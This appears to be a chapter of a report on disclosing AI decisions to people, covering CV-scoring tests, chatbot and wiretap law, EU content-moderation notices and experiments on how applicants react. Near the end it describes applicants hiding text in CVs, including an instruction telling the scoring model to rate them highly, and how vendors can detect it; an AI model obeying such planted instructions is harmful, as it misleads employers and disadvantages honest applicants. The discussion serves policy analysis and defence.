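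Both models are nearly two years old and the study used exam questions, not CVs, so the share of hiring rationales that leave something out may not be 75%. But this kind of omission matters to an applicant, because a model may have taken age or sex into account even if its rationale never mentions them. The study doesn't show that Teresa's rationale is wrong. Stock-control software may well have lowered her score, but the rationale alone cannot establish that.

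### Changing one fact

A better way to find out is to change only one fact in the CV and score it again. This is close to what the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case. Suppose Teresa's CV also shows a 14-month gap before her warehouse job, and the rationale didn't mention the gap. The vendor scores four versions of the CV ten times each. The recruiter's cut-off is 84, the lowest score among the CVs that got read.

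| Version of the CV | Average score | Range over ten runs | Would the recruiter have read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Teresa sent it | 71 | 68 to 74 | No |
| Adds six years of stock-control software | 86 | 83 to 89 | Usually |
| Closes the 14-month gap | 78 | 75 to 81 | No |
| Changes "Teresa" to "Thomas" | 71 | 68 to 74 | No |

In this invented example, the rationale was right about the software, which was worth 15 points, but left out the gap, which was worth seven. Changing the name had no detectable effect.

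The vendor has to score each version of Teresa's CV more than once because the same CV can get different scores, as Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026) found when it tested two recruitment platforms. If the vendor scored each version only once, it might get 74 for the original and 71 for a changed one, then tell her that the change had lowered her score by three points when it had no effect.

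The test must also use the same model, prompt and criteria that produced the original score. Vendors replace models, so a test on the current model may not explain a score from an earlier one. Teresa can't run the test herself because she has no access to the platform and the employer might treat ten nearly identical applications as spam.

Even a careful test only covers the changes somebody thought to try. If nobody tries closing the gap, nobody learns that it lowered the score by seven points. Two changes can also have no effect separately but raise the score when the vendor makes both. And the test shows which facts affected the score, but not whether they should have. An employer might reasonably care about stock-control software, but would find it harder to defend the penalty for the gap.

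### What a person can do with an explanation

A person needs to see the data to correct a mistake in it. A model's reasons are of little use if they are based on somebody else's employment history. The copy of the report provided for by the FCRA is most useful in these cases, particularly if a vendor has gathered information that the applicant never supplied. Teresa's problem is slightly different, because her CV contained no error but left something out, and she would learn that only from the reason given for the decision.

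Showing discrimination usually takes more than one person's explanation. Suppose the model takes one point off for women's names, and repeated scores of the same CV typically vary by about two points either side of the average. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, the vendor would need to score one CV about 63 times with a woman's name and 63 times with a man's, and the result would apply only to that CV. A convincing case would need the same comparison across many CVs, or the scores and outcomes of many real applicants, which only the companies have.

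An individual explanation can still show someone what to investigate. Teresa's seven-point penalty for the gap in her employment might matter legally if she was on maternity or medical leave, and the model's own two sentences would not have led anyone to ask about that. In the Workday case, Judge Lin let one applicant's disability claim proceed in June 2026 on the allegation that the tools treat employment gaps linked to medical leave as a stand-in for disability.

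For someone who wants to try again, the one-fact test is by far the most useful because it shows what would have changed the result. Teresa can add the software to her CV tonight if she can do so truthfully, but it will help at other employers only if their criteria are similar. Such a test could also produce findings that embarrass the vendor. Privacy International found that generic CVs written by AI scored higher than CVs written by people, even though the AI versions left out obvious information. An employer using a platform like that might have to tell Teresa that a chatbot's version of her CV would have scored better than her own.

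## Customer service and content moderation

Legislators wrote most of the laws on automated decisions with jobs, loans and homes in mind. Suppose Teresa asks an online shop to refund a €90 coat with a broken zip, and the shop refuses. She complains on a social network, writing "I could strangle whoever designed this zip", and the platform hides her comment. A model may have judged her both times, but most of the rules that would have helped her as a job applicant don't apply.

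The Colorado General Assembly limited its new act to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services, so the act doesn't cover a refund on a coat. It also excludes customer service triage, fraud prevention and content moderation by name. Despite the triage exclusion, the act could still cover an insurer's software for sorting complaints if the sorting materially influenced whose claim got paid. The other two exclusions have no such limit, so a bank might argue that the act doesn't cover a fraud score that blocks someone's account, even though it covers banking.

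Similarly, the EU AI Act does not include ordinary customer service or content moderation among the eight areas in which it treats software as high-risk (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*). Article 22 of the GDPR applies in any sector, but losing an account that provides someone's income is far more likely to meet its test than being refused a refund on a coat.

### The chatbot and the call centre

In a hypothetical case, Teresa asks a shop for a refund, and a chat window opens with the message "You're chatting with an AI assistant". The assistant asks for her order number and politely tells her that the shop can't offer a refund. It doesn't mention that a fraud-prevention vendor's model has scored her request 83 out of 100 for risk, or that the shop refuses any request that scores above 80.

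In the second, Teresa phones and speaks to Daniel, a human agent. His screen shows a model's summary of her account and the line "Recommend: decline". Daniel has another caller waiting, so he reads out the refusal.

| | Chatbot with a hidden score | Daniel with a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What talks to Teresa | A model | A person |
| What judges her | The vendor's scoring model and the shop's cut-off | The model that wrote the recommendation, and Daniel if he considers it |
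| What a chatbot law makes the companies disclose | That she is talking to an AI | Nothing |
| What she is likely to conclude | The chatbot refused her | Daniel refused her |

She gets it wrong in both cases. The notice in the chat window is true, but it may lead her to blame the chatbot, which only passed on the result. If she then asks for a human, the shop can transfer her to Daniel, who sees the same score.

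A shop could also put Teresa's order history and its refund policy into a foundation model's prompt and let that one model both decide and reply. The notice would then at least refer to the right software.

### Scores that customers don't see

Companies scored their customers long before they had foundation models. In *I Got Access to My Secret Consumer Score* (2019), the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill asked Sift, which used purpose-built software to score how trustworthy customers were, for its file on her. The file was more than 400 pages long and included messages she had sent to Airbnb hosts, years of food orders through Yelp and a log of when she had opened a cryptocurrency app. An outside company can hold this much information about a customer who has never dealt with it.

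Shops have a reasonable argument for keeping such scores secret. If a shop reveals that three refund requests in a month raise the score, a fraudster will stop at two. Colorado accepts a version of this argument, since its act exempts disclosures that would compromise a legally required fraud prevention programme.

The argument is strongest for keeping the factors and the threshold secret, and weak for hiding the existence of the score. Fraudsters will assume that a shop checks for fraud. An honest customer may not, and she needs to know that there is something to dispute. Most flagged customers may be honest, even if the software is quite accurate by the usual measures. Say a shop receives 10,000 refund requests, of which 100 are fraudulent. If its software flags 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 honest ones, which is 198, then 71% of the 278 flagged customers are honest.

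### What chatbot laws disclose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required vendors to design any system that interacts directly with people so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission published its guidance on 20 July. According to its press release, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), the aim is to help people "recognise when they are interacting with AI" and when AI has made or altered content.

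According to Kowalski, the guidance covers chatbots and AI hotlines, and the disclosure must come no later than the first interaction. The guidance excludes customer service staff who use AI assistance, AI responses that another person passes on, and automated transcription. All three exclusions apply to Daniel's call, so it falls outside the duty. The wording of Article 50(1) supports the same conclusion, because Teresa interacts with Daniel and only Daniel interacts with the model.

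Another paragraph of Article 50, which may apply to some call centres, requires deployers to tell people when they use an emotion recognition system on them. The Act defines such a system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which would cover software that detects anger in the sound of Teresa's voice. Software that detects anger in a transcript of her words probably isn't covered, since text isn't biometric data, even though it could give her the same label, "angry customer".

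American chatbot laws are narrower still. Under Utah's law, as amended in 2025, a business using generative AI in an ordinary consumer transaction has to disclose this only if the customer clearly asks whether she is dealing with a human. Maine's law, from the same year, forbids businesses to use a chatbot in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human, unless they give a clear notice. A shop can comply with both laws without mentioning the 83. Colorado's act does not fill the gap. It exempts chatbots that provide information or answer questions, provided that nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and that a usage policy forbids using them that way.

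These laws prevent customers from being misled into thinking that a machine is a person. Customers might speak differently if they knew they were talking to a machine. Daniel's case is different because a person is delivering a machine's opinion as if it were his own or the company's.

### Lawsuits over the unseen listener

The closest thing to a legal challenge to Daniel's screen is a group of lawsuits that customers have brought under the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 against the AI companies that supply call centres and restaurants. Section 631 of the Act prohibits anyone from learning the contents of a communication in transit without the consent of all the parties. Section 632 prohibits recording or eavesdropping on confidential communications without everyone's consent.

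A party to a conversation cannot wiretap it, so a lot of the argument has been about whether the AI vendor is a third party. Judges start from two cases. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), the court held that a man who taped his own phone call had not broken section 631, because the other person knew he was listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked someone to listen in on her call with her ex-husband. The California Supreme Court held that this could violate the statute because it involved an "unannounced second auditor", whether a person or a mechanical device.

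Courts disagree on whether a vendor's AI is a tape recorder or a second listener. Some treat the vendor as an extension of its customer, and so as a tape recorder, unless it uses the calls for its own purposes. Others apply the capability test, which treats the vendor as a second listener if it *could* use the calls for its own purposes.

#### Ambriz v. Google

Google sells Cloud Contact Center AI, which offers a "virtual agent" that talks to callers. If a call then passes to a human, the software allegedly keeps recording and analysing it to give that person transcripts, suggestions and "smart replies", according to Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Dismisses Complaint Accusing Google of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls* (2024). Misael Ambriz, who had called Verizon, sued over it. This is close to Daniel's situation, with Google's software in the role of the model on his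 screen.

The federal court in San Francisco dismissed the first version of the complaint in June 2024 but let an amended one proceed on 10 February 2025. According to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025), the court chose the capability test. Google's terms allowed it to use data from the calls for its own purposes if the client business gave permission, which was enough at this stage. The court also rejected Google's argument that its software isn't a "person" and so couldn't have broken the law, because Google is legally a person and acted through the software.

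The parties have since argued over what the callers had been told. In June 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss a third amended complaint. It argued that Home Depot, Uber, Discover and Verizon had told callers that they used outside providers to record and assist with calls, and that Google "strictly requires all its customers to provide" such disclosures, according to MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026). The plaintiffs replied in August that Google needed consent itself and could not rely on its clients' policies for it, according to MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026). Google filed its final brief on the motion in September, the last step reported in MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026).

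The plaintiffs' point matters beyond this case because every company in the chain would prefer that another company tell the customer. Google has no direct relationship with a Verizon caller, so it requires its clients to make the disclosure. The judge has to decide whether a sentence in a client's privacy policy counts as the caller's consent to Google.

#### Taylor v. ConverseNow

Eliza Taylor called a Domino's in Delano, California, to order a delivery. An automated voice answered, "Thank you for calling Domino's. How can I help you today?" She gave her name, address and credit card details, believing that only Domino's was on the line. The voice was an assistant from ConverseNow, a vendor whose assistants work in more than a thousand restaurants in 43 states. According to her complaint, the assistant gives itself a name and describes itself as a store employee.

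ConverseNow argued that it couldn't have intercepted the call because it was the one that answered. The judge was not persuaded, writing in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that customers "think they are talking with Domino's" when ConverseNow has redirected the call. She also adopted the capability test, and noted that ConverseNow's privacy policy described using the information to improve its products and advertisements. She denied the motion to dismiss on 11 August 2025, assuming for that purpose that Taylor's allegations were true. ConverseNow has since agreed to settle, according to MLex's *ConverseNow settles proposed privacy class action in US over AI agents* (2026), so the allegations are unlikely to go to trial.

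Taking a pizza order isn't much of a judgment, but the case is useful here because Taylor may well have realised that she was talking to a machine. She says she didn't know whose machine it was, and a chatbot law would not have required anyone to tell her.

#### Rulings that went the other way

In November 2025 a federal court in San Diego also let callers continue a suit against Invoca, whose software allegedly spots phrases and detects sentiment in calls. But in January 2026 a federal court in Illinois dismissed a similar suit against RingCentral and a dental company, Heartland Dental, according to *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026). The plaintiff had sued only under the federal Wiretap Act, which exempts communications providers acting in the ordinary course of business. RingCentral sold an AI phone service, so analysing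 calls was its ordinary business.

The callers in both cases said they knew nothing about the analysis. The difference between the cases was the statute. Even under California's own act, a San Francisco state court rejected a claim because it held that the AI phone company Dialpad was exempt as a telephone provider, according to *S.F. Court Rejects Claims That Dialpad's AI Enhancements Violate Wiretapping Law* by Keker, Van Nest & Peters, the law firm that represented Dialpad. A vendor that runs the phone line may therefore be safer from such claims than one that only analyses the calls, though the caller knows equally little about either.

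California's SB 690, which the governor signed in 2026, limits private suits over certain website and app tracking tools starting in January 2027. It does not limit claims over wiretapping or call recording, according to Venable's *State Quick Hits California Privacy Law Update* (2026).

### What callers know

None of this litigation includes a survey of callers. The plaintiffs' statements about what they knew are allegations that help their case, and they come from people who did find out, who must be a small minority of callers. Farley and Saladrigas write that plaintiffs' lawyers search vendors' marketing for descriptions of transcription and model training, and for lists of customers to sue next. So at least some of these discoveries probably began on a vendor's website rather than with something a caller heard on the phone.

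Callers often hear that the company is recording the call. In a newer suit, *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, which began in July 2026, a woman who called a Chipotle restaurant says she heard that the call "will be recorded". *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) explains her complaint's argument that this gives no notice that an outside AI company is receiving the call and using it for its own purposes. That seems right in ordinary English, since most people who hear the sentence probably picture a recording that a manager might play back in a dispute, not software that works out what they want while they are still talking.

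But if Thompson and Ambriz win everything they ask for, companies will change the sentence to something like "an outside company's AI will process this call". That would be an improvement, because callers would know who was listening. Teresa would still not learn that the software had advised Daniel to refuse her, because these statutes prohibit listening without consent and don't limit how a company judges a caller who has consented.

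### When a platform hides a post

Content moderation is the exception to the pattern, at least in Europe. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to send someone a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their post, suspends their account or cuts off their payments for breaking the law or the service's rules. The duty has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to other services since February 2024.

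The statement must include the facts the platform relied on, the rule or law it applied and how to challenge the decision. It must also, "where applicable", describe the use of automated means in taking the decision, and say whether automated means detected the content. Teresa might receive something like this:

> We hid your comment because it breaks our rule against threats of violence. Our automated systems found the comment and made the decision. You can appeal free of charge within six months.

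Teresa the commenter is better off than Teresa the applicant in one respect, because she hears about her own case at the time, without asking. The platform has to mention automated detection even if a human made the final decision. There is an exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which mostly means spam.

Article 20 gives her the right to appeal. Platforms other than small ones must accept complaints for at least six months after the decision and decide them under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, not solely by automated means. The Act doesn't set a minimum time for staff to look at the comment or require them to look before seeing the software's verdict, so an appeal could become another case like Daniel's.

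Article 15 requires services other than small ones to publish a yearly report on their moderation, including what they use automated tools for, indicators of the tools' accuracy and their possible rate of error. Teresa can get some idea of her chances from these figures. If a platform's tool is wrong about 5% of the comments it removes and it removes a million, 50,000 people have good grounds for appeal, though she can't learn from the report whether she is one of them.

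The statement doesn't say what kind of software was used. "Automated means" covers a list of banned words, a program that recognises copies of known images, a small classifier trained on old decisions and a foundation model. A banned-word list that contains "strangle" would have hidden Teresa's comment without judging what she meant. A foundation model should be able to recognise that she is cross about a zip. If it hid the comment anyway, that is a different mistake, and she would want to appeal it differently.

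### How platforms fill in the field

Online platforms also have to send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Each entry records whether automated means detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. Researchers can study hundreds of millions of entries in this one database, whereas under New York's rules they had to search employers' websites one at a time.

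*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2024) analyses 156 million moderation decisions made by social media platforms over two months. Platforms detected and decided most cases by automated means, but X, formerly Twitter, reported using only non-automated methods. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X.

A network of X's size is unlikely to have found all its rule-breaking posts by hand. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci give more reason for doubt in *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2025). They compared the eight largest social media platforms' transparency reports with all 353 million entries those platforms submitted to the database in its first 100 days. A remarkable fraction of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies.

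This check only compares two things the platform wrote about itself, so it can catch a platform that contradicts itself but not one that gives the same wrong answer in both places. Nobody outside the company can tell what hid Teresa's comment by looking at it.

Some of the errors may come from honest differences in classification rather than evasion. Suppose a model gives a comment a 97% chance of breaking the rules, and a moderator confirms the removal after a five-second review. One platform could call that a partially automated decision, and another could call it a human decision with automated detection. A statistician comparing the two would find a difference in automation even though both used the same process.

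Both studies cover the database's first months, in 2023, when platforms were still connecting their systems to it. The Commission has since standardised the platforms' transparency reports, with new data collection rules from July 2025, which should make the two sources easier to compare. These changes won't settle what "partially" automated means when a moderator agrees with a machine's decision.

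### What users believe about who removed their post

Job applicants tend to blame software for rejections, but users whose posts disappear have not always done so. For *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned* (2018), Myers West studied reports from 519 people who had experienced moderation on social media. The platforms explained little, so users came up with their own theories. Some thought another user had reported them, and some suspected the company of political bias. Like the job applicants, they were guessing, but they often held a person responsible.

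The study is old, and its participants chose to describe their experience, so they were probably angrier than average. People who have since read many notices about "our automated systems" may well guess differently.

*"Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?"* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after one of their posts was removed, a better method for capturing impressions while they were fresh. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand why it had happened. People who were given an explanation were more likely to think the removal fair. However, users can understand why a post was removed without knowing what removed it. As with job applicants, checking this would require the company's own records, because the European database contains no personal data.

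In a second study, *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received explanations for why their posts were removed were less likely to have later posts removed, and explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. The study was observational, and moderators may choose to give explanations to the users most likely to listen. Still, it suggests that bots can teach users the rules about as well as volunteer moderators can.

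### Showing that the moderator was an AI

Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues tested the effect on trust more directly in *Shall AI Moderators Be Made Visible?* (2022). They built a simulated social network, which almost 400 people used for two days. Participants came across a moderated harassing comment that was either plainly harsh or ambiguous. The site attributed the moderation to other users, to an automated system or to nobody in particular. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the six resulting versions.

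People saw less accountability in the moderation system and trusted the decision less when the site named an AI than when it named other users. The difference was largest for the ambiguous comment. There was no difference in how fair or objective people thought the moderation was, or in how well they felt they understood it.

The pattern makes sense because anybody would remove an obviously abusive comment, so it hardly matters who does. An unclear comment, such as Teresa's remark about strangling a designer, requires judgment, which people doubt a machine has. A platform that discloses its use of AI should therefore expect the most distrust over the decisions most worth questioning. That may be a good thing, but it gives the platform a reason not to disclose.

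Several things limit how far the result applies to Teresa. Participants saw someone else's comment removed, and people whose own comments are removed may care less about who did it than about getting them back. The experiment compared AI with other users, not with the paid moderators who do much of this work on large platforms. It also predates ChatGPT, so participants may have imagined something cruder than the models that now read their posts. It is also unclear why participants rated the AI as equally fair but trusted it less. They may have thought it had followed the rules but could not be held accountable for its decision.

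### Foundation models as moderators

Moderation software has changed similarly to hiring software. Older classifiers learned from thousands of posts that a platform's staff had labelled, whereas a foundation model can work from the written rule. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that take a platform's policy and a post and return a verdict with reasoning. OpenAI published the weights, so a platform can run these models on its own servers without OpenAI seeing Teresa's comment.

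The largest platforms have been adding foundation models to their existing systems. Meta said in January 2025 that it had begun using large language models to give a second opinion on some content before it took action. A few months later it reported that in early tests such models did better than the software it already used and, for some policies, better than its human reviewers. Meta was reporting on its own tests, but the improvement is plausible, since a model that reads a whole sentence should make fewer mistakes about words with several meanings, such as "zip".

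A platform's choice of model can decide what happens to a post. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems the same set of more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people. These included general models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and specialised moderation tools from OpenAI, Mistral and Google. The systems gave identical sentences markedly different hate speech ratings, and the gaps were especially large for some groups.

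Disagreement between the models shows that two platforms with the same written rule could treat the same sentence differently because they had bought different models, and that one platform could change its treatment of a group by switching suppliers. It doesn't show which system was right. All of those models are also now more than a year old, and artificial sentences lack the context of real posts.

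The European database would not record such a change, because decisions by a ten-year-old classifier and by this year's foundation model both go in as "fully automated". If Meta's older software flags a comment like Teresa's and a language model clears it, the comment stays up. Meta has imposed no restriction, so it owes no statement of reasons and makes no entry, and Teresa never finds out that two models read her comment.

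## What changes when people are told

If the supermarket chain had told Teresa that a model would score her CV, she might have decided not to apply or written the CV differently. After the rejection, she might have trusted the decision less or asked for a person to look again. Experiments on hiring cover all four reactions. Researchers have watched thousands of real applicants decide whether to continue an application, but have hardly studied whether people contest the result.

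### Whether people apply

Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, advertised a real web developer job in the United States and invited all 726 applicants to answer five written interview questions. In otherwise identical emails, a randomly chosen group read that AI software would evaluate their answers, and the rest read that a hiring team would. Among women, 51.6% completed the interview when they expected human evaluators and about 69% when they expected AI. Among men, the rates were 60.4% and about 48%.

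Three-quarters of the applicants were men, so the two changes roughly cancelled out. Overall completion was 58.3% with human evaluators and 52.5% with AI, a gap that could be due to chance. Only about 170 women took part, so the rise among them could be anywhere from about 2 to 33 percentage points. In a separate survey of 129 tech workers, women were more likely to expect bias against themselves from human evaluators than from AI, while men expected no difference. The result might differ in an industry where women expect less bias from people.

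Three of the same researchers later ran a larger experiment and found a much smaller effect. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) invited 2,535 applicants for three kinds of tech job to record answers to interview questions. They told some applicants that AI would evaluate the recording and others that the hiring team would. Completion was 3 percentage points lower with AI, though the data were consistent with anything from about seven points lower to one point higher. The interview format made a much larger difference: 40% completed a recorded interview, while 68% of applicants invited to a live online interview took part.

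This makes it harder to interpret surveys in which people say that AI drove them away. *Greenhouse Survey Reveals 64% of Job Seekers Have AI Interviews*, an unsigned summary of one such survey, reports that 38% of American jobseekers said they had abandoned a hiring process that included an AI interview. Some may have objected to being judged by a machine, and others to spending an evening talking to a screen.

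Unlike Avery's two experiments, *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model like the one that scored Teresa. The researchers asked 1,191 people in Britain to write a short application file, then put them in groups of four. Anyone who applied won £16 if their file ranked first in the group and nothing otherwise, while anyone who didn't apply got £4. On average, applying paid more for anyone with more than a one-in-four chance of ranking first. Each participant decided four times, once for each way of ranking the files.

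| Who ranked the files | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|
| A human | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| A human who had seen GPT-4o's scores | 32.4% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o, after seeing the human's scores | 31.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 30.0% | 28.8% |

The falls in applications are small, and the difference between men and women is too small to support strong conclusions. Keeping a human in charge of the final score retained most of the men and about half of the women who would otherwise have dropped out. GPT-4o mostly put off people who had avoided a competitive payment scheme earlier in the study. Women in that group received the best GPT-4o scores, yet only 19% of them applied when it did the ranking, compared with 23% when a human did.

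All three experiments compare AI with a human evaluator, but an employer deciding whether to post a notice is usually choosing between disclosing the use of AI and saying nothing. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a Stanford working paper, reports a field experiment that tested that choice. The 4,562 jobseekers were told that AI would match them with employers, that humans would, or nothing about who did the matching. Participation was about a quarter lower in the AI group than in either of the others. People told nothing behaved much like people told to expect a human, which gives a platform a commercial reason not to disclose its use of AI. The experiment is about matching, though, and jobseekers may mind that more or less than having a model score their applications.

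### How they present themselves

People who do apply describe themselves differently when they expect an AI to assess them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, who tended to emphasize their analytical side and play down their intuition.

In one of the studies, researchers advertised the same event-planning job twice on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, once saying that an AI would assess applications and once saying that a human would. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The average was 4.41 among those told an AI would assess them and 4.02 among those told a human would. Upwork didn't allow proper random assignment, and the difference was only just statistically significant.

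The controlled studies are more convincing. In one, 1,138 people answered questions about how they approach tasks on a seven-point scale. They averaged 5.42 for being analytical when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI. Expecting an AI raised the average more than twice as much as expecting a human did.

Participants did this because they believed that AI assessment mainly rewards analytical traits. Goergen and colleagues tested that explanation by getting people to doubt the belief. They had 2,321 people compete for places in a research pool by ranking four analytical and four intuitive attributes from most to least like themselves. The positions of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they are all ranked first and 26 if they are all ranked last. The median total was 18 for people who expected an algorithm to assess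 them and 20 for people who expected a person. It was also 20 for a third group, who expected an algorithm but first had to write down why they might be wrong about what it was good at.

The belief could hurt Teresa's chances. If she learned from a notice only that an AI would assess her, she might replace the line about settling arguments on the night shift with one about stock errors. That would remove some of the evidence that she had supervised staff, which was the experience the model was assessing.

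The shift can also change who gets the job. Goergen and colleagues imagined an employer that selects everyone who averages above 6 for being analytical, and found that 27% of participants would pass only if they expected an AI. That figure overstates the effect of the notice because it doesn't subtract the people who would pass only with a human assessor, and because people's answers to the same questions change somewhat over several days anyway. The researchers also chose the cut-off, although they say others gave similar patterns.

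### Gaming

Opponents of disclosure worry mostly that people will game the model by changing what it sees to score higher without being better suited to the job. Shops use much the same argument to defend keeping their fraud scores secret. Goergen and colleagues' results give the worry some support, since people changed their answers after learning only what kind of assessor they faced.

But in the experiments, those people were told only that an AI or an algorithm was involved, which is roughly what Ontario's law requires, so they guessed based on a stereotype. When the researchers weakened the stereotype, the distortion went away. The vaguest notices may therefore cause the most pointless gaming. In *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior* (2025), a follow-up article for managers, Goergen and colleagues recommend "radical transparency" about what the AI evaluates.

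More detail does help dishonest applicants. If applicants know that the tool checks for experience with stock-control software, Teresa can mention hers, but someone else can invent some. The extra risk is slight for a requirement like this, because the job advertisement already lists it and an interviewer can ask about it. A tool that scores personality is harder to protect against false claims, because an employer can't easily check whether someone is calm under pressure. An employer with such a tool has a better reason to keep the scoring method secret, but not to hide its use of the tool.

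The crudest way some applicants game the system is by hiding text in their CVs that software can read but a recruiter can't see, such as a list of keywords or an instruction to rate the candidate highly. Keywords could already fool older filters, but an instruction can work only on a model that reads the vendor's instructions and the applicant's CV together, so that problem came with foundation models.

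None of these experiments counted hidden text, so they can't show whether a notice causes it. However, people seem to change their behaviour on suspicion alone, even without a notice. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 real applicants who had taken a game-based test from Equalture, a recruitment software company that had not said who or what would assess them. On a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm), the applicants averaged 4.69, and those who suspected an algorithm more strongly said they had adjusted their behaviour more. The link was weak, with suspicion explaining between 1% and 2% of the differences in adjustment, and the survey can't show which came first.

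Notices are rare, but most of the recruiters Enhancv interviewed had heard the rumour that software rejects most CVs. An applicant who believes it can add hidden text to a CV once and send that file to fifty employers, whether or not any of them gives notice. A notice might persuade a few more people to try this, but the idea is already on TikTok.

Ontario offers a way to test whether notices lead applicants to hide text in their CVs, because its disclosure rule, in force since January 2026, exempts employers with fewer than 25 employees. The share of Ontario postings that mention AI-related terms rose from 9% in October 2025 to 28% in May 2026, according to HR Reporter's *Ontario*, which cites economists at the job site Indeed. Some of those postings may mention AI only as part of the work. A vendor with customers above and below the 25-employee line could compare how often CVs contained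 hidden text before and after the rule took effect. If notices cause applicants to hide text, the share of CVs containing it should have risen more among the larger employers.

Vendors can also deal with hidden text directly by comparing the words their software extracts with the words visible on the page. This works equally well whether applicants were told about the AI or only suspected it, while keeping quiet does nothing about applicants who suspect it anyway.

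### Whether they trust the outcome

Findings from experiments on trust conflict over whether people prefer a human judge. In *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler had participants do paid tasks as workers, then choose whether a human manager or an algorithm would decide between them and a rival. Workers were averse to the algorithm, but chose it more often when they knew it ignored their gender. Irlenbusch and colleagues point out that everyone in this experiment applied, so it measures which judge people prefer, not whether they would decline to apply.

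The largest field experiment found the opposite preference. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company that received about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The company randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two, and 78% of those with a choice took the AI. Applicants interviewed by the AI were about as likely to recommend the company to a friend as those interviewed by a human, but fewer reported gender discrimination (3.3% against 6.0%) and more received job offers (9.7% against 8.7%).

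The agent told these applicants at the start that it was an AI, and 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to one. But the agent only asked the questions. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and made every decision, and the applicants knew that too. The result shows that people are willing to talk to a disclosed AI when a person judges them afterwards. Teresa's case is the reverse, since she dealt with nobody and a model judged her. The company was also the experiment's partner, and after the study ended Jabarian became its unpaid chief AI economist.

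Ratings of an interview are also weak evidence of how people take a rejection. The best evidence comes from an experiment with nearly 250 people, described in the University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* (2025). Participants applied for a role in an online exercise, learned whether they had got it, and read that the decision came from a hiring manager, an algorithm or a manager using an algorithm. They thought the decision was about equally fair in all three cases. But with so few people split across three kinds of decision-maker and two outcomes, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

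Participants did change their minds when they read that the algorithm had made 1,000 decisions and was known not to be biased. They rated the process less fair than when they read no such claim, though the same claim made a human manager's process seem fairer. In the study by Dargnies and colleagues, by contrast, workers became more favorable to an algorithm that ignored gender. One explanation for the difference is that "it doesn't use your gender" describes what goes into the software, while "it isn't biased" is the company's judgment of its own tool.

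Participants also responded well to a reason for the decision, such as a missing qualification. That is a reason to tell Teresa about the stock-control software rather than assure her that the vendor has tested its product. In the experiment on visible AI moderators, however, people trusted a decision less if it was attributed to an AI, mainly when the comment was ambiguous. The same might happen with hard cases in hiring.

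### Whether they challenge it

The evidence is thinnest on what changes when people are told. In the closest study, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American jobseekers to choose between two imaginary hiring systems, eight times each. The systems differed in who made the decision, how often it was wrong, and whether applicants got an explanation, could opt out or could appeal. The researchers varied each feature separately so they could estimate how much it affected people's choices. The results suggest that applicants value such procedures for more than correcting mistakes.

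Nobody in the experiment had lost a job or had to write an appeal, and people who like having a right of appeal may never use it. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites two studies in which people thought better of an organisation that added a manager's review after an AI rejection. Those studies measured reactions to the organisation, not whether people would have asked for a manager's review themselves.

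Applicants may also have reason to hesitate before asking for a person. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, those who chose the AI interviewer had lower test scores on average than those who chose a human, so employers could infer something about applicants from their choice. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from the same data. In the model, when employers draw this inference and applicants don't realise it, stronger applicants do better and weaker ones do worse than if the company had assigned interviewers at random. Someone who accepts a notice's offer of a human reader could be judged in the same way if the recruiter can see who asked.

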